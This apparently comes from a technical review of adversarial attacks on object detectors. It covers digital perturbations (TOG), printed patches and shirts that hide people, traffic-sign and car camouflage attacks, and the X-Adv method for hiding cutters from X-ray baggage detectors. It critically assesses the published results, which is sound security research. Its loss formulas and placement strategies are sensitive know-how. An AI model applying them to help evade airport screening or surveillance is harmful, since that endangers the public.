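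This change removed the conflict in the original fabrication loss, which had pushed the real objects' boxes down while pushing all the others up. On SSD512, whose clean mAP was the same in both papers, fabrication now lowered mAP to 0.50 instead of 8.34. A high success rate for fabrication is easy to reach, however, because an image counts as a success if the detector reports even one more box than before.

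The untargeted attack reduced mAP to between 0.43 and 0.86 on the four YOLOv3 and SSD models on VOC, and to 2.64 on Faster R-CNN, which the first report had not tested. In three of four example photographs, it made Faster R-CNN miss the real objects and report false ones. In the fourth, which showed two cats, the detector reported nothing. The vanishing attack made it report nothing in all four. This attack took no longer to compute than the untargeted one (0.77 against 0.98 seconds per image on YOLOv3-D) and distorted the image about equally. An attacker with full access to these models could therefore choose a particular kind of error with practically no increase in computing time or distortion.

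An independent test produced much weaker effects. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote TOG for another software library and ran it on COCO, again with ten steps but with a slightly larger limit on pixel changes. YOLOv3's mAP fell from 52.8 to 21.7 under the untargeted attack, 32.1 under vanishing and 38.3 under fabrication. In its second paper, the Georgia Tech group had reported 3.52, 0.41 and 1.46 for a YOLOv3 model with a similar clean score. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their results may differ from the originals because they worked from the published description. The evidence for the near-zero scores therefore comes mainly from the Georgia Tech group's own code and models. The weaker results don't show that the detector is robust, since a flaw in the rewritten attack's optimisation could also produce them.

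### One perturbation for every image, and attacks on other models

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. The last row of the table above shows a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes that the attacker can add to any image. Chow and colleagues made it by going through 12,800 training images repeatedly. For each image, they computed the extra change that would make its objects vanish, added it to the pattern and clipped the total to the usual limit. This took eight hours for YOLOv3-M. Adding the finished pattern to a new image takes about a thousandth of a second, compared with 0.37 seconds for a vanishing attack computed for that image.

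The universal pattern is much weaker. It leaves SSD512 with an mAP of 46.17, more than half its clean score, presumably because a single pattern cannot be adapted to the objects in each scene. Chow and colleagues call it a black-box attack because using it requires no access to the detector. But computing the pattern does require access, and they tested each pattern on the same detector they computed it for, so the scores in the table are little evidence of how well an attacker without access would do.

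The transfer test in the first report used one picture, the person on the bicycle, with perturbations computed on SSD300. The vanishing and universal perturbations also hid both objects from SSD512. The least-likely mislabelling attack fooled SSD512 too, but it produced extra boxes instead of the chosen labels, and the most-likely version failed. On the two YOLOv3 models, some attacks failed and others caused a different error from the intended one. One picture is weak evidence, but it suggests that a perturbation can fool another model without causing the error the attacker intended.

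*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* measured transfer on the full VOC test set, but only for untargeted attacks. Each row below shows the model used to compute the attack, and each column shows the mAP of the model that received the altered images.

| Computed on | YOLOv3-D | YOLOv3-M | SSD300 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.43 | 71.84 | 76.11 | 79.83 | 67.37 |
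| YOLOv3-D | 0.56 | 60.13 | 72.70 | 73.86 | 55.57 |
| YOLOv3-M | 74.62 | 0.43 | 73.27 | 75.27 | 59.10 |
| SSD300 | 56.87 | 42.85 | 0.86 | 38.79 | 50.36 |
| SSD512 | 56.21 | 46.00 | 58.00 | 0.74 | 35.98 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.47 | 68.60 | 75.80 | 78.09 | 2.64 |

Attacks that almost completely defeat the detector they were computed on often have little effect on another. Images computed on Faster R-CNN lowered SSD300's score by only 0.31 points, even though both detectors use the same type of feature network. Attacks computed on SSD transferred better, but even the strongest transfer, from SSD300 to SSD512, left SSD512 with almost half its clean score. Of the three rival attacks compared, one, UEA, transferred better than TOG from Faster R-CNN, cutting SSD300's score to 47.08. But UEA changed pixels by up to 34 per cent of the range, about eleven times TOG's limit, so people would notice it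 more easily.

An attack can weaken when the image size changes, even against the same model. One computed for YOLOv3-D at 416 by 416 pixels cut its mAP to 0.56% at that size, but shrinking the attacked images to 352 by 352 raised it to 25.26%. Shrinking removes some of the fine detail the perturbation depends on.

### Detection transformers and detectors that take text

Detection transformers lack the parts that TOG exploits in YOLOv3. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Corrupting Attention* that these models have no dense map of objectness scores to attack. An attacker can still hide an object by pushing every output slot towards "no object". Zhang and colleagues had already hidden most people from DETR in this way.

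Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, found DETR vulnerable even to basic untargeted attacks that raise its classification loss. The altered images transferred well between versions of DETR but much less well to Faster R-CNN. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) then designed AFOG, an attack for this type of detector, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, a Georgia Tech paper co-written by one of TOG's original authors. AFOG learns which regions of the image are most vulnerable and concentrates the perturbation there. It worked on twelve detection transformers, and Yahn and colleagues report improvements of up to 83 per cent over earlier attacks.

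Jayasundara and colleagues went further and left the detector's output out of the loss. In a detection transformer's encoder, each cell of the feature map takes in information from other cells, and attention weights determine how much it takes from each. The attack changes the pixels until the weights for cells inside detected boxes match a corrupted pattern, such as one in which every cell counts equally. With the same pixel limit and number of steps as TOG, this lowered DETR's mAP on COCO from 42.1 to 0.97, while AFOG lowered it to 4.1 and random changes of the same size lowered it to 39.9. A larger model, DINO with a Swin-L feature network, fell from 56.8 to 1.44. Size gave only a little protection, as a version of DINO with over a billion parameters still fell from 62.1 to 11.56.

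These results contradict an earlier suggestion by Nguyen and colleagues that more recent detectors might be more robust. They had found that DETR lost only 8 per cent of its mAP when they attacked it with full access, but they used EBAD, a method designed for transfer. Stronger white-box attacks have since removed nearly all of DETR's accuracy. However, Jayasundara and colleagues report only mAP, so a security operator can learn less about missed objects from their figures than from the TOG papers.

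There is less evidence for open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever classes a user names in text. In the transfer tests by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack computed on four older detectors reduced the mAP of two versions of one such model, Grounding DINO, by 9.1 and 6.1 per cent. Random noise alone reduced it by 2.9 and 2.5 per cent. DETR's history is a reason to doubt that such small losses indicate robustness against an attacker who has the weights. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) treats misclassification and disappearance as separate goals, and reports high success rates for both on Grounding DINO and another open-vocabulary model, GLIP. However, its attacker tampers with the model while someone adapts it to a new task, which requires different access from altering an image.

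Older and newer whole-image attacks are limited in practice because they alter the picture after the camera has taken it. TOG changes about 97 per cent of an image's pixels, each by a precisely computed amount. To do this at a checkpoint, an attacker would have to alter the data between the scanner and the detector, which a passenger who controls only the contents of a bag cannot do. A physical attack has to change the scene itself, and its effect must survive the sensor's imaging process.

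## Printed patterns that relabel a stop sign or hide a person

An attacker who alters the scene usually prints a pattern and attaches it to an object. The printer, lighting and camera then determine the pixel values, and the distance and angle may change from frame to frame. Changes as faint as TOG's would rarely survive these conditions, so most physical attacks use conspicuous patterns. These patterns rely on surface colour, so the results below apply to ordinary cameras, not X-ray scanners.

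### Stop signs, indoors and from a moving car

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, printed altered stop signs and tested them on Faster R-CNN. They had full access to the model, which knew 80 everyday classes. Two of the attacks were targeted, with "person" and "sports ball" as the chosen labels, and the third was untargeted. None aimed for "background". For a targeted sign, they minimised

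average over views and backgrounds of [ (1/m) · Σ L_i ] + c · ‖x′ − x‖²

Here L_i is the classification loss against the chosen label for the i-th of the m regions that the detector's first stage proposes. The second term penalises the difference between the altered sign x′ and an ordinary one x. A smaller c gives a more conspicuous pattern that works under more conditions.

This averaging is called expectation over transformation. In each step, software places the sign on random backgrounds, rotates, shifts and rescales it, and computes the loss for these simulated views. Suppose pattern A gives "stop sign" a confidence of 0.05 from straight ahead and 0.90 from two other positions, while pattern B gives 0.40 from all three. An attacker who optimises for the first view alone will choose A, which fails in the other two. The averages are 0.62 for A and 0.40 for B, so an attacker who optimises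 the average will choose B, which stays below a threshold of 0.5 in all three views. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a pixel change that helps in one view and does equal harm in another cancels out.

Averaging keeps a pattern effective only in the kinds of view the attacker simulates. Chen and colleagues did not simulate the distortion of a sign seen from the side, and at 60 degrees, the steepest angle they tested, the detector recognised all three signs as stop signs.

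They photographed each sign indoors from 15 combinations of distance and angle, then filmed it from a car approaching at 5 to 15 miles per hour in a parking lot. The detector's top label counted only if its confidence was at least 30 per cent. The table shows what the detector reported.

| Sign and setting | Images | Chosen label | Another wrong label | No detection | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
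| "Person", indoors | 15 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Sports ball", indoors | 15 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Untargeted, indoors | 15 | – | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| "Person", moving car | 405 | 190 | 0 | 214 | 1 |
| "Sports ball", moving car | 445 | 161 | 0 | 284 | 0 |
| Untargeted, moving car | 367 | – | 6 | 361 | 0 |

Indoors, the detector labelled the person sign "person" in 87 per cent of photographs. It labelled the sports-ball sign "sports ball" in 40 per cent, and more often called it a cake. Each of these targeted signs avoided the label "stop sign" in 14 of 15 photographs, compared with 11 for the untargeted sign. The limit on distortion, set by c, was the same for the sports-ball sign as for the untargeted sign and stricter for the person sign, so a looser limit does not explain the difference. With 15 photographs, though, a difference of three could be chance.

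From the car, the most common result for all three signs was no detection, although no loss function rewarded this. Distance alone cannot explain it, because the detector recognised an ordinary stop sign beside the altered one in every frame. The relabelling attack probably failed in part and hid the sign by leaving every class below the threshold, as happened midway through the untargeted attack on the knife. This evidence is weaker than the number of frames suggests, because only one approach was reported for each sign and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

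Chen and colleagues also ran the indoor photographs through seven other detectors and counted how often each still found a stop sign. Together, the seven found one in 60 of 105 cases for the person sign, 75 for the sports-ball sign and 102 for the untargeted sign. One model, a Faster R-CNN with a larger feature network, almost never recognised the two targeted signs as stop signs, while three others did so in nearly every photograph. The counts do not show whether the fooled models reported the chosen label, another wrong label or nothing.

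### Which score to lower to hide a person

People vary more than stop signs do, in clothing, build and posture, so Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, optimised one pattern over photographs of many people. They ran the detector YOLOv2 on each photograph and pasted the current pattern onto every person it found, randomly varying the pattern's size, rotation, brightness and noise. They then adjusted the pattern to lower the detector's score. Two other terms in the loss favoured printable colours and smooth transitions between neighbouring pixels.

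Like YOLOv3, YOLOv2 multiplies objectness by class probability, but its class probabilities add up to 1. Thys and colleagues compared patterns that lowered the "person" probability, the objectness or the product of the two. They set the confidence threshold at 0.4, a reasonable setting for the detector on unaltered images.

| Pattern on the person | Recall (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.14 |
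| Lowers the class probability | 77.58 |
| Lowers the product | 39.31 |
| Lowers the objectness | 26.46 |

The 100 per cent figure was guaranteed because the same detector supplied the reference boxes. Lowering the class probability beat random noise by only about 10 points, and it tended to change the label instead of removing the detection. For example, suppose a box on a person has an objectness of 0.90 and a "person" probability of 0.90, so its confidence is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. If the attack cuts the "person" probability to 0.10, the remaining 0.90 goes to other classes. If "teddy bear" gets 0.80, the detector reports a teddy bear with a confidence of 0.72. If the attack instead cuts the objectness to 0.10, as TOG's vanishing loss would, no label can have a confidence above 0.10.

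In the study by Thys and colleagues, one of the patterns that lowered the product came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Lowering either factor reduces the product, so the optimisation can still produce a pattern that the detector gives a different label. They add that such a pattern transfers less well to models whose training data lacks the substitute class.

All these figures come from patterns that software pasted into photographs. Thys and colleagues also printed a pattern and filmed people holding it. They write that it worked "quite well" but give no success rate. They found that their patterns did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

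### From pasted patterns to printed shirts

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, supplied the missing measurements. They optimised patterns on 10,000 photographs of people, with the loss

L = average over views and images of Σ_i max(S_i + 1, 0)²

where S_i is the raw score of the i-th candidate box and a positive value means a detection. A box with a score of 2 contributes 9 to the loss, a box at 0 contributes 1, and any box at −1 or below contributes nothing. The optimisation therefore works hardest on the most confident boxes and spends no effort on boxes already well below the detection threshold. Wu and colleagues call all these scores objectness, but in one-stage detectors such as YOLOv2 the score measures the strength of the class "person". Their results are therefore not a clean second test of the comparison by Thys and colleagues.

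The next table gives the AP for people in digital tests. The two versions of Faster R-CNN differ in whether they propose regions from feature maps at one resolution or several.

| Pattern | Faster R-CNN, one resolution | Faster R-CNN, several | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Computed on the same detector | 24.5 | 23.5 | 10.7 | 17.8 |
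| Computed on YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |

A plain grey rectangle causes more than half of the fall on both versions of Faster R-CNN by covering part of the person. On the YOLO models, most of the fall comes from the optimised pattern. The YOLOv2 pattern works better against Faster R-CNN than patterns computed on Faster R-CNN itself. Patterns transfer poorly from Faster R-CNN to YOLO. One computed on the one-resolution version leaves YOLOv3 at 57.6, only 8 points below its score with the grey rectangle.

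Wu and colleagues then printed the patterns as posters and photographed people holding them at 15 locations. They counted a photo as a success only if no box appeared on the person, and as a partial success if a box covered less than half of the person. The optimised posters beat the controls but were less effective than the digital versions. A control poster with the YOLOv2 pattern upside down did poorly, so a colourful rectangle of that kind was not enough to make the detectors fail.

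To find out why printing weakened the attack, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls", which are printed photographs of people with small paper patterns laid on top. The dolls have no cloth folds and need no large-format printing, yet they worked only slightly better than the posters. The researchers conclude that the imaging process, including the camera's processing, pixelation and compression, causes most of the loss.

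In the last test, a person wore shirts printed with the patterns at ten locations. The best shirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about half of the photographs but worked poorly against other detectors. This success rate is not directly comparable with the digital AP of 10.7. The detector often drew several partial boxes on people it still found, which made the shirts look more effective by AP than by success rate.

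Averaging over views also had limits in the shirt experiments. Wu and colleagues added simulated fabric distortion to the optimisation to help the pattern cope with folds, but the resulting pattern did worse on posters, on shirts and in digital tests, probably because the harder simulation made a good pattern more difficult to find. Simulating ordinary changes in brightness, angle and position did help when measured by AP, though the gain was smaller when they counted successes. On testing, *AdvScene* (2026) argues that averaging improves how an attacker generates a pattern, but that the pattern's effect in a real scene still depends on the camera's path, the object's pose, the distance and the surroundings.

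### Newer patterns, a model car and a real car

Later methods simulate the scene more realistically, and their reported success rates are higher. *AdvReal* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) optimises clothing patterns in flat images and on three-dimensional models of people at the same time, with simulated lighting and moving fabric. In physical tests against YOLOv12, its patterns succeeded in 70.13 per cent of cases on average, compared with 21.65 per cent for T-SEA and 19.70 per cent for AdvTexture, two earlier methods. The low rates for the earlier methods suggest that a published pattern may do poorly against a newer detector and under another group's test conditions.

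Huang and colleagues report success rates above 90 per cent from the front and at an oblique angle with the camera four metres away. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also reports high success, but its patterns worked best between 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, much closer than most surveillance cameras are to the people they film. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found that its patches transferred well in digital tests to some models the attacker could not inspect. That transfer was lacking in tests with real people, which the paper attributes partly to losses from printing and filming.

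*R-PGA* (2026) covered a 1:24 model car with an optimised texture and photographed it about 1,200 times from all sides in weak, normal and strong light. YOLOv3's AP fell from 0.91 to 0.28 on average and was lowest in normal light, at 0.18.

Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a real Peugeot 307 in a different camouflage texture and compared the results with digital simulations and a scale model. Their preprint, *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, has not been peer reviewed. The table shows the percentage of vehicles missed, first without and then with the camouflage. RT-DETR is a detection transformer.

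| Test | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital simulation | 28.8 → 59.5 | 29.2 → 63.2 | 13.1 → 63.3 |
| Scale model | 31.6 → 19.8 | 39.7 → 47.3 | 32.8 → 62.8 |
| Real car | 3.9 → 17.0 | 4.7 → 10.5 | 0.0 → 2.5 |

On the real car, the camouflage raised the miss rate by 2.5 to 13.1 percentage points for some detectors, compared with 31 to 50 in simulation, while Faster R-CNN and SSD missed slightly fewer vehicles with it. Di and colleagues say the attack weakened progressively from one stage to the next, but YOLOv5 missed the scale model less often with the camouflage than without it. YOLOv5's precision on the scale model also dropped from 97.4 to 45.1 per cent, so the attack mostly produced incorrect boxes there. The two sets of photographs were taken about a week apart, so differences of a few points could come from the weather or the camera positions.

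The study cannot isolate the effect of the camera. Di and colleagues optimised the texture against YOLOv3 for a different car, then stretched it to fit the Peugeot, enlarged it from model scale and printed it on film. Each step may have weakened it, and the windows, wheels and headlights remained visible. Their results are good evidence that a texture with a strong effect in simulation can have little effect on a real car. They are weaker evidence about how well an attacker could do by optimising the texture for that car from the start.

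Where the camouflage worked, some detectors missed the car entirely, while others labelled it a vase, a skateboard or a suitcase. In 26 drone photographs, YOLOv5 labelled the car a snowboard and Faster R-CNN labelled it a bottle, but Di and colleagues give no success rate for this view. In another 200 photographs taken towards evening, YOLOv5's miss rate fell to 7.6 per cent, presumably because the camera recorded less of the texture in poor light.

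Other aerial tests also found a gap between digital and physical results. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) placed printed patterns in desert scenes and found them "entirely ineffective". Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, had more success against YOLOv3 with full access to the model. But the arrangement of patterns that worked best digitally, cutting objectness by 85.5 per cent on average, was not the best outdoors. Digital tests can therefore mislead an evaluator about both which attack is most effective and how effective it is.

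### Traffic signs in cars on the market

Commercial products are harder to attack because the attacker usually cannot inspect the model, and the model is only one part of the product. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against the sign recognition of one commercial car in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested whether such attacks also succeed against other cars.

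Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which gave five combinations of car and sign. The researchers rebuilt three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because none had public code, and computed each on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN. This made 30 test combinations, each tested in three drives at 5 miles per hour. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

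Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed in every drive, and the other two, both against stop-sign detection in the same car, succeeded in every drive. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers' transfer tests. FTE, which had worked on an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, failed on all four cars. An attack that works every time on one car can therefore fail on others, so a demonstration on a single car is weak evidence about cars in general.

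Part of the reason may be memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. In such a car, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to prevent its detection throughout the approach, while an attacker who wants a false sign displayed needs only one successful moment. If an approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack succeeds with probability f_j in stretch j, the estimated success rates are

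hiding: f_1 · f_2 · … · f_m

false sign: 1 − (1 − f_1) · (1 − f_2) · … · (1 − f_m)

If an attack has an independent 50 per cent chance of working in each of five stretches, hiding an object in all five succeeds about 3 per cent of the time, while producing a false sign in at least one succeeds about 97 per cent of the time. The usual measure, average success per frame, is 50 per cent in both cases.

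Wang and colleagues then reprinted the attacks, measured them outdoors on research models, and applied the hiding formula. The transfer columns are averages over six other models.

| Hiding attack | Full access, per frame (%) | Full access, car with memory (%) | Transfer, per frame (%) | Transfer, car with memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
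| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

RP2's average is misleading because its success varied with distance. With full access, it hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car with memory would almost certainly register it. ShapeShifter's person sign, which the detector recognised in one frame out of 405, would likewise have failed against a car that stored a sign after a single frame. SIB also has a version that creates false signs, and its estimated success against a car with memory was much higher, at 87.6 per cent with full access and 64.2 per cent in transfer.

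The formula probably underestimates how often hiding attacks succeed. It treats success in one stretch of road as independent of success in the next, but the pattern and the detector stay the same, so successes are likely to occur together. Memory also cannot explain all the failures in the commercial cars. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and the only car that an attack fooled did remember them. The attacks on the car without memory more likely failed because they transferred poorly to an unknown model, which may also explain many of the failures in the other cars.

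## X-ray baggage detectors: the X-Adv experiments of 2023

Printed patterns like those on the shirts, cars and stop signs do not work on a baggage scanner. Liu and colleagues presented X-Adv, an attack designed for this sensor, at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2023. They describe it as the first physical adversarial attack on detectors of prohibited items in X-ray images. Other researchers had attacked a full-body X-ray scanner in 2014, but not through a neural network. Most of the X-Adv experiments are untargeted. One experiment instead changes the loss so that the detector labels the prohibited item "background". This experiment gives the most direct evidence on whether the attacker's goal affects how many weapons a detector misses.

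### What the attacker controls

The attacker in this study is a passenger who adds specially shaped objects to a bag that contains a prohibited item. The passenger cannot edit the image after the scan, as TOG requires, so the formula x′ = x + δ no longer describes what the attacker can do. The attacked image is instead

x′ = R(contents of the bag + added objects)

where R stands for everything the scanner and its software do to turn a bag into a picture. The attacker chooses the objects, and R determines which pixels change and by how much. The attenuation law restricts the changes further. An added object can remove radiation but never add any, so it can darken parts of the image but not brighten them.

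Liu and colleagues also rule out covering the prohibited item. A passenger does not control how a bag lies on the belt, so an attack that relied on covering the item would often fail. It would also reveal little about the detector, because the item would no longer be visible in the scan. In X-Adv, the added objects lie near the item, other luggage may overlap them, and the detector has to fail while the item is still visible.

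The study includes white-box and transfer tests. In the transfer tests, the attacker knows only what task the target detector performs. Liu and colleagues exclude attacks that work by trial and error, since no inspector would let a passenger run one bag through the scanner repeatedly.

Unlike the camera attacks, which adjusted surface colours, X-Adv adjusts the shape of an object, because a scan preserves outline and thickness. Software simulates how a scanner would depict a given shape, so the attacker can compute how a small change in shape would affect the detector's loss. X-Adv also computes a position for each object. Both steps depend on the simulation, because the attacker cannot inspect the real scanner's software.

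### Untargeted attacks on OPIXray

Liu and colleagues trained four detectors: SSD, Faster R-CNN, and two with add-ons for X-ray images. One add-on is DOAM, which Wei and colleagues designed for overlapping objects. The other, LIM, comes from *Towards Real-world X-ray Security Inspection* and is meant to suppress irrelevant information around an item.

The comparison includes unoptimised objects of the same kind as a control, and two older attacks adapted to X-ray images: MeshAdv, which optimises the shape of an object, and AdvPatch, which optimises a flat pattern that nobody could build as a real object. The table gives mAP on OPIXray, a set of scans containing cutters, when the attacker has full access to the detector.

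| Added to the scan | SSD | Faster R-CNN | DOAM | LIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.23 | 64.92 | 74.02 | 73.07 |
| Unoptimised objects | 61.46 | 53.05 | 67.79 | 66.44 |
| MeshAdv | 52.77 | 49.49 | 56.36 | 59.60 |
| AdvPatch | 40.91 | 50.19 | 42.04 | 49.69 |
| X-Adv | 19.20 | 23.33 | 23.05 | 22.46 |

X-Adv lowers mAP by 42 to 53 points. The unoptimised objects lower it by 6 to 12 points, so clutter alone accounts for 12 to 29 per cent of the fall, depending on the detector, and the optimisation accounts for the rest.

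The control does not fully support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the weakness does not come from poor training. Objects with neither an optimised shape nor an optimised position lower scores far less, but a few harmless objects still caused a 12-point drop, which is hardly a sign of robustness. All four detectors also scored below 75 on clean scans, whereas the ten newer ones that Cani and colleagues trained on OPIXray scored between 79.0 and 92.8.

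X-Adv's large lead over the older attacks in the table comes mostly from the positions of its objects, so the lead is weak evidence that X-Adv finds better shapes. MeshAdv and AdvPatch kept their objects in fixed positions, while X-Adv computed a position for each scan. When Liu and colleagues put X-Adv's objects in fixed positions as well, DOAM's mAP was 51.64, slightly lower than with MeshAdv and almost 10 points higher than with AdvPatch.

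Results also varied widely among the five classes of cutter, which the average does not show. Under X-Adv, DOAM's AP ranged from 4.05 to 64.80 across the classes. One class was already difficult to detect without an attack, with an AP of 40.88.

### A smaller fall on HiXray

On HiXray, the collection of real airport scans, the same attack lowered mAP by 24 to 32 points.

| Added to the scan | SSD | Faster R-CNN | DOAM | LIM |
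|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.06 | 66.91 | 63.43 | 64.84 |
| Unoptimised objects | 56.94 | 58.60 | 54.23 | 55.34 |
| X-Adv | 33.41 | 39.39 | 38.96 | 32.53 |

Part of the difference comes from laptops. DOAM's AP for laptops was 97.14 without an attack and 95.49 with it, and the other three detectors' AP fell only slightly more. Liu and colleagues suggest that a laptop fills so much of the image that the detector still has plenty of evidence when small objects are placed nearby. They did not test this, but it fits the results for tablets and mobile phones, which also kept most of their AP.

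The average includes non-metallic lighters, which none of the four detectors could find even without an attack. The highest clean AP for this class was 0.08, so the attack had almost nothing to reduce. Without laptops and these lighters, DOAM's mean AP over the other six classes falls from 68.5 to 36.0, a loss of 32 points instead of 24, though still much less than on OPIXray. The six classes also differ greatly. For three of them, DOAM's AP under attack was between 3 and 6, so a detector can retain an mAP of 39 while losing almost all ability to detect some items.

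Liu and colleagues attacked only scans with a single prohibited item, about 3,227 of the 9,069 in the HiXray test set. If the reported scores also cover the scans they didn't attack, those scans raise the average and make the attack look weaker than it is.

### Attacks computed on another detector

Liu and colleagues tested transfer by computing the objects on each detector and trying them on the other three. Each range below covers the results for one target detector across the three surrogates used against it.

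| Target | OPIXray, full access | OPIXray, transfer | HiXray, full access | HiXray, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 19.20 | 26.90–45.60 | 33.41 | 42.27–50.32 |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.33 | 28.37–30.01 | 39.39 | 41.28–47.94 |
| DOAM | 23.05 | 38.59–55.12 | 38.96 | 44.99–48.18 |
| LIM | 22.46 | 39.31–53.67 | 32.53 | 40.45–48.75 |

Averaged over all pairs of detectors, the transferred attacks lowered mAP by 32 points on OPIXray and 19 on HiXray, about two thirds of the drop with full access in both cases. TOG's faint pixel changes transferred much less well, and some hardly affected a second detector. A plausible reason is that TOG relies on fine detail that only one model responds to, whereas an added object changes a visible region of the scan for every model. Part of the transferred effect also comes simply from the clutter that added objects create, since unoptimised objects lowered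 the same four detectors' mAP by an average of 9 points on OPIXray.

These tests give the attacker more knowledge than readers might expect from the word "transfer". The surrogate and the target were trained on the same collection of images. The attack software also started from the same scan that was used to test the target, so the attacker knew in advance exactly how the packed bag would look. The four detectors are also closely related, since all of them use the same feature network, VGG-16, and Wei and colleagues originally built DOAM on top of SSD. Shared components do not guarantee transfer, because TOG failed to carry over from Faster R-CNN to SSD300, but the results still provide little evidence about detectors of a different design.

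In another experiment, Liu and colleagues computed objects on a DOAM model trained on HiXray, which contains no knives, and used them against a DOAM model trained on OPIXray. The mAP was 29.40, compared with 23.05 for objects computed on OPIXray. The attack therefore does not depend on the kind of item it was optimised for. It also did more damage than any attack transferred to DOAM from another design. Either a shared design matters more than shared training images, or the objects' positions were still adapted to the new scans. The description of the experiment is consistent with both explanations.

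### Eighty scans of real luggage

Pasting simulated objects into existing scans does not show whether the attack works on a real scanner. To test this, Liu and colleagues computed objects using a DOAM model, printed them, and packed them in boxes with prohibited cutters and everyday items lent by staff and students. Workers then ran the boxes through a commercial scanner of a type common at stations and airports. The scanner was a different model from the one used to calibrate the simulation, so the attack did not depend on matching one machine exactly.

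Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on 80 scans with four classes of cutter. They had trained all three on other scans from the same type of machine. Besides the computed positions, they tested two less controlled arrangements to imitate how things move about in luggage, with the objects either slightly shifted and turned or lying anywhere in the bag. The table gives mAP.

| Condition | DOAM | Faster R-CNN | LIM |
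|---|---|---|---|
| No added objects | 91.35 | 95.35 | 96.20 |
| Digital version of the attack | 30.28 | 27.18 | 29.56 |
| Printed objects, computed positions | 33.16 | 24.67 | 29.46 |
| Printed objects, slightly moved | 50.97 | 57.38 | 51.38 |
| Printed objects, random positions | 76.17 | 75.57 | 77.26 |

With computed positions, the physical attacks were weaker than the digital ones only against DOAM, and by less than 3 points. Against LIM the two results were practically equal, and against Faster R-CNN the printed objects did slightly better. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the physical attacks as weaker and attribute this to the usual gap between simulation and reality. In the camera attacks, by contrast, the camouflaged Peugeot retained little of its simulated effect. A scanner has its own fixed source of radiation and a fixed distance to the bag, so it is easier to simulate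 accurately than a street in changing daylight.

The loss comes from placement. Moving the objects slightly from their computed positions removes between 31 and 46 per cent of the attack's effect, and placing them at random removes almost three quarters. For a bag that someone has carried to a checkpoint, the results for moved objects are more relevant than those for computed positions, which describe the worst case for the operator.

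Even the remaining effect at random positions is hard to interpret, because the physical experiment had no control with unoptimised objects. The detectors lost 15 to 20 points when the objects were placed at random. In the digital tests on OPIXray, they had lost 6 to 12 points with unoptimised objects, so ordinary clutter may explain much of the loss. Wu and colleagues could rule out this explanation for their posters because they also photographed people holding control patterns.

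The sample is also small, with 80 scans and about 20 cutters in each of the four classes. Finding or missing one more cutter changes the recall for its class by about 5 points and can change mAP by more than a point, so two or three cutters could account for the small differences between digital and physical results. The scans also share a small set of printed objects, so they are not 80 independent trials of the method. But the fall in mAP from above 90 to around 30, on three detectors, is far too large to be chance.

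Repeating the experiment with objects computed for other kinds of item gave an mAP of 45.52 instead of 33.16. Liu and colleagues call the result slightly weaker, but the difference of 12 points is about a fifth of the attack's effect on DOAM.

All these results are mAP scores for an untargeted attack, so they do not reveal how many knives would have gone unreported.

### Replacing the loss

For the background-targeted version, Liu and colleagues kept the rest of the method and replaced the loss. Instead of raising the classification loss from training, the attacker now lowers the cross-entropy between all the predicted boxes and the background class, which in its simplest form is

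L_bg = Σ_i −log p_i

where p_i is the probability that the detector gives "background" for box i. As in the knife example, the push towards "background" is strongest on boxes that currently report something. Here it acts on all of them, whether they lie on the knife or elsewhere in the bag.

The untargeted loss has a very different effect on boxes away from the knife. If it covers all candidate boxes, as a training loss normally does, it includes thousands of empty ones whose correct label is "background". Raising the loss makes that label less probable, which pushes each empty box slightly towards some prohibited class. Chow and colleagues' fabrication attack fills a photograph with false detections in the same way. An untargeted attacker who wants only to spoil the label on the knife may therefore also produce false boxes around it.

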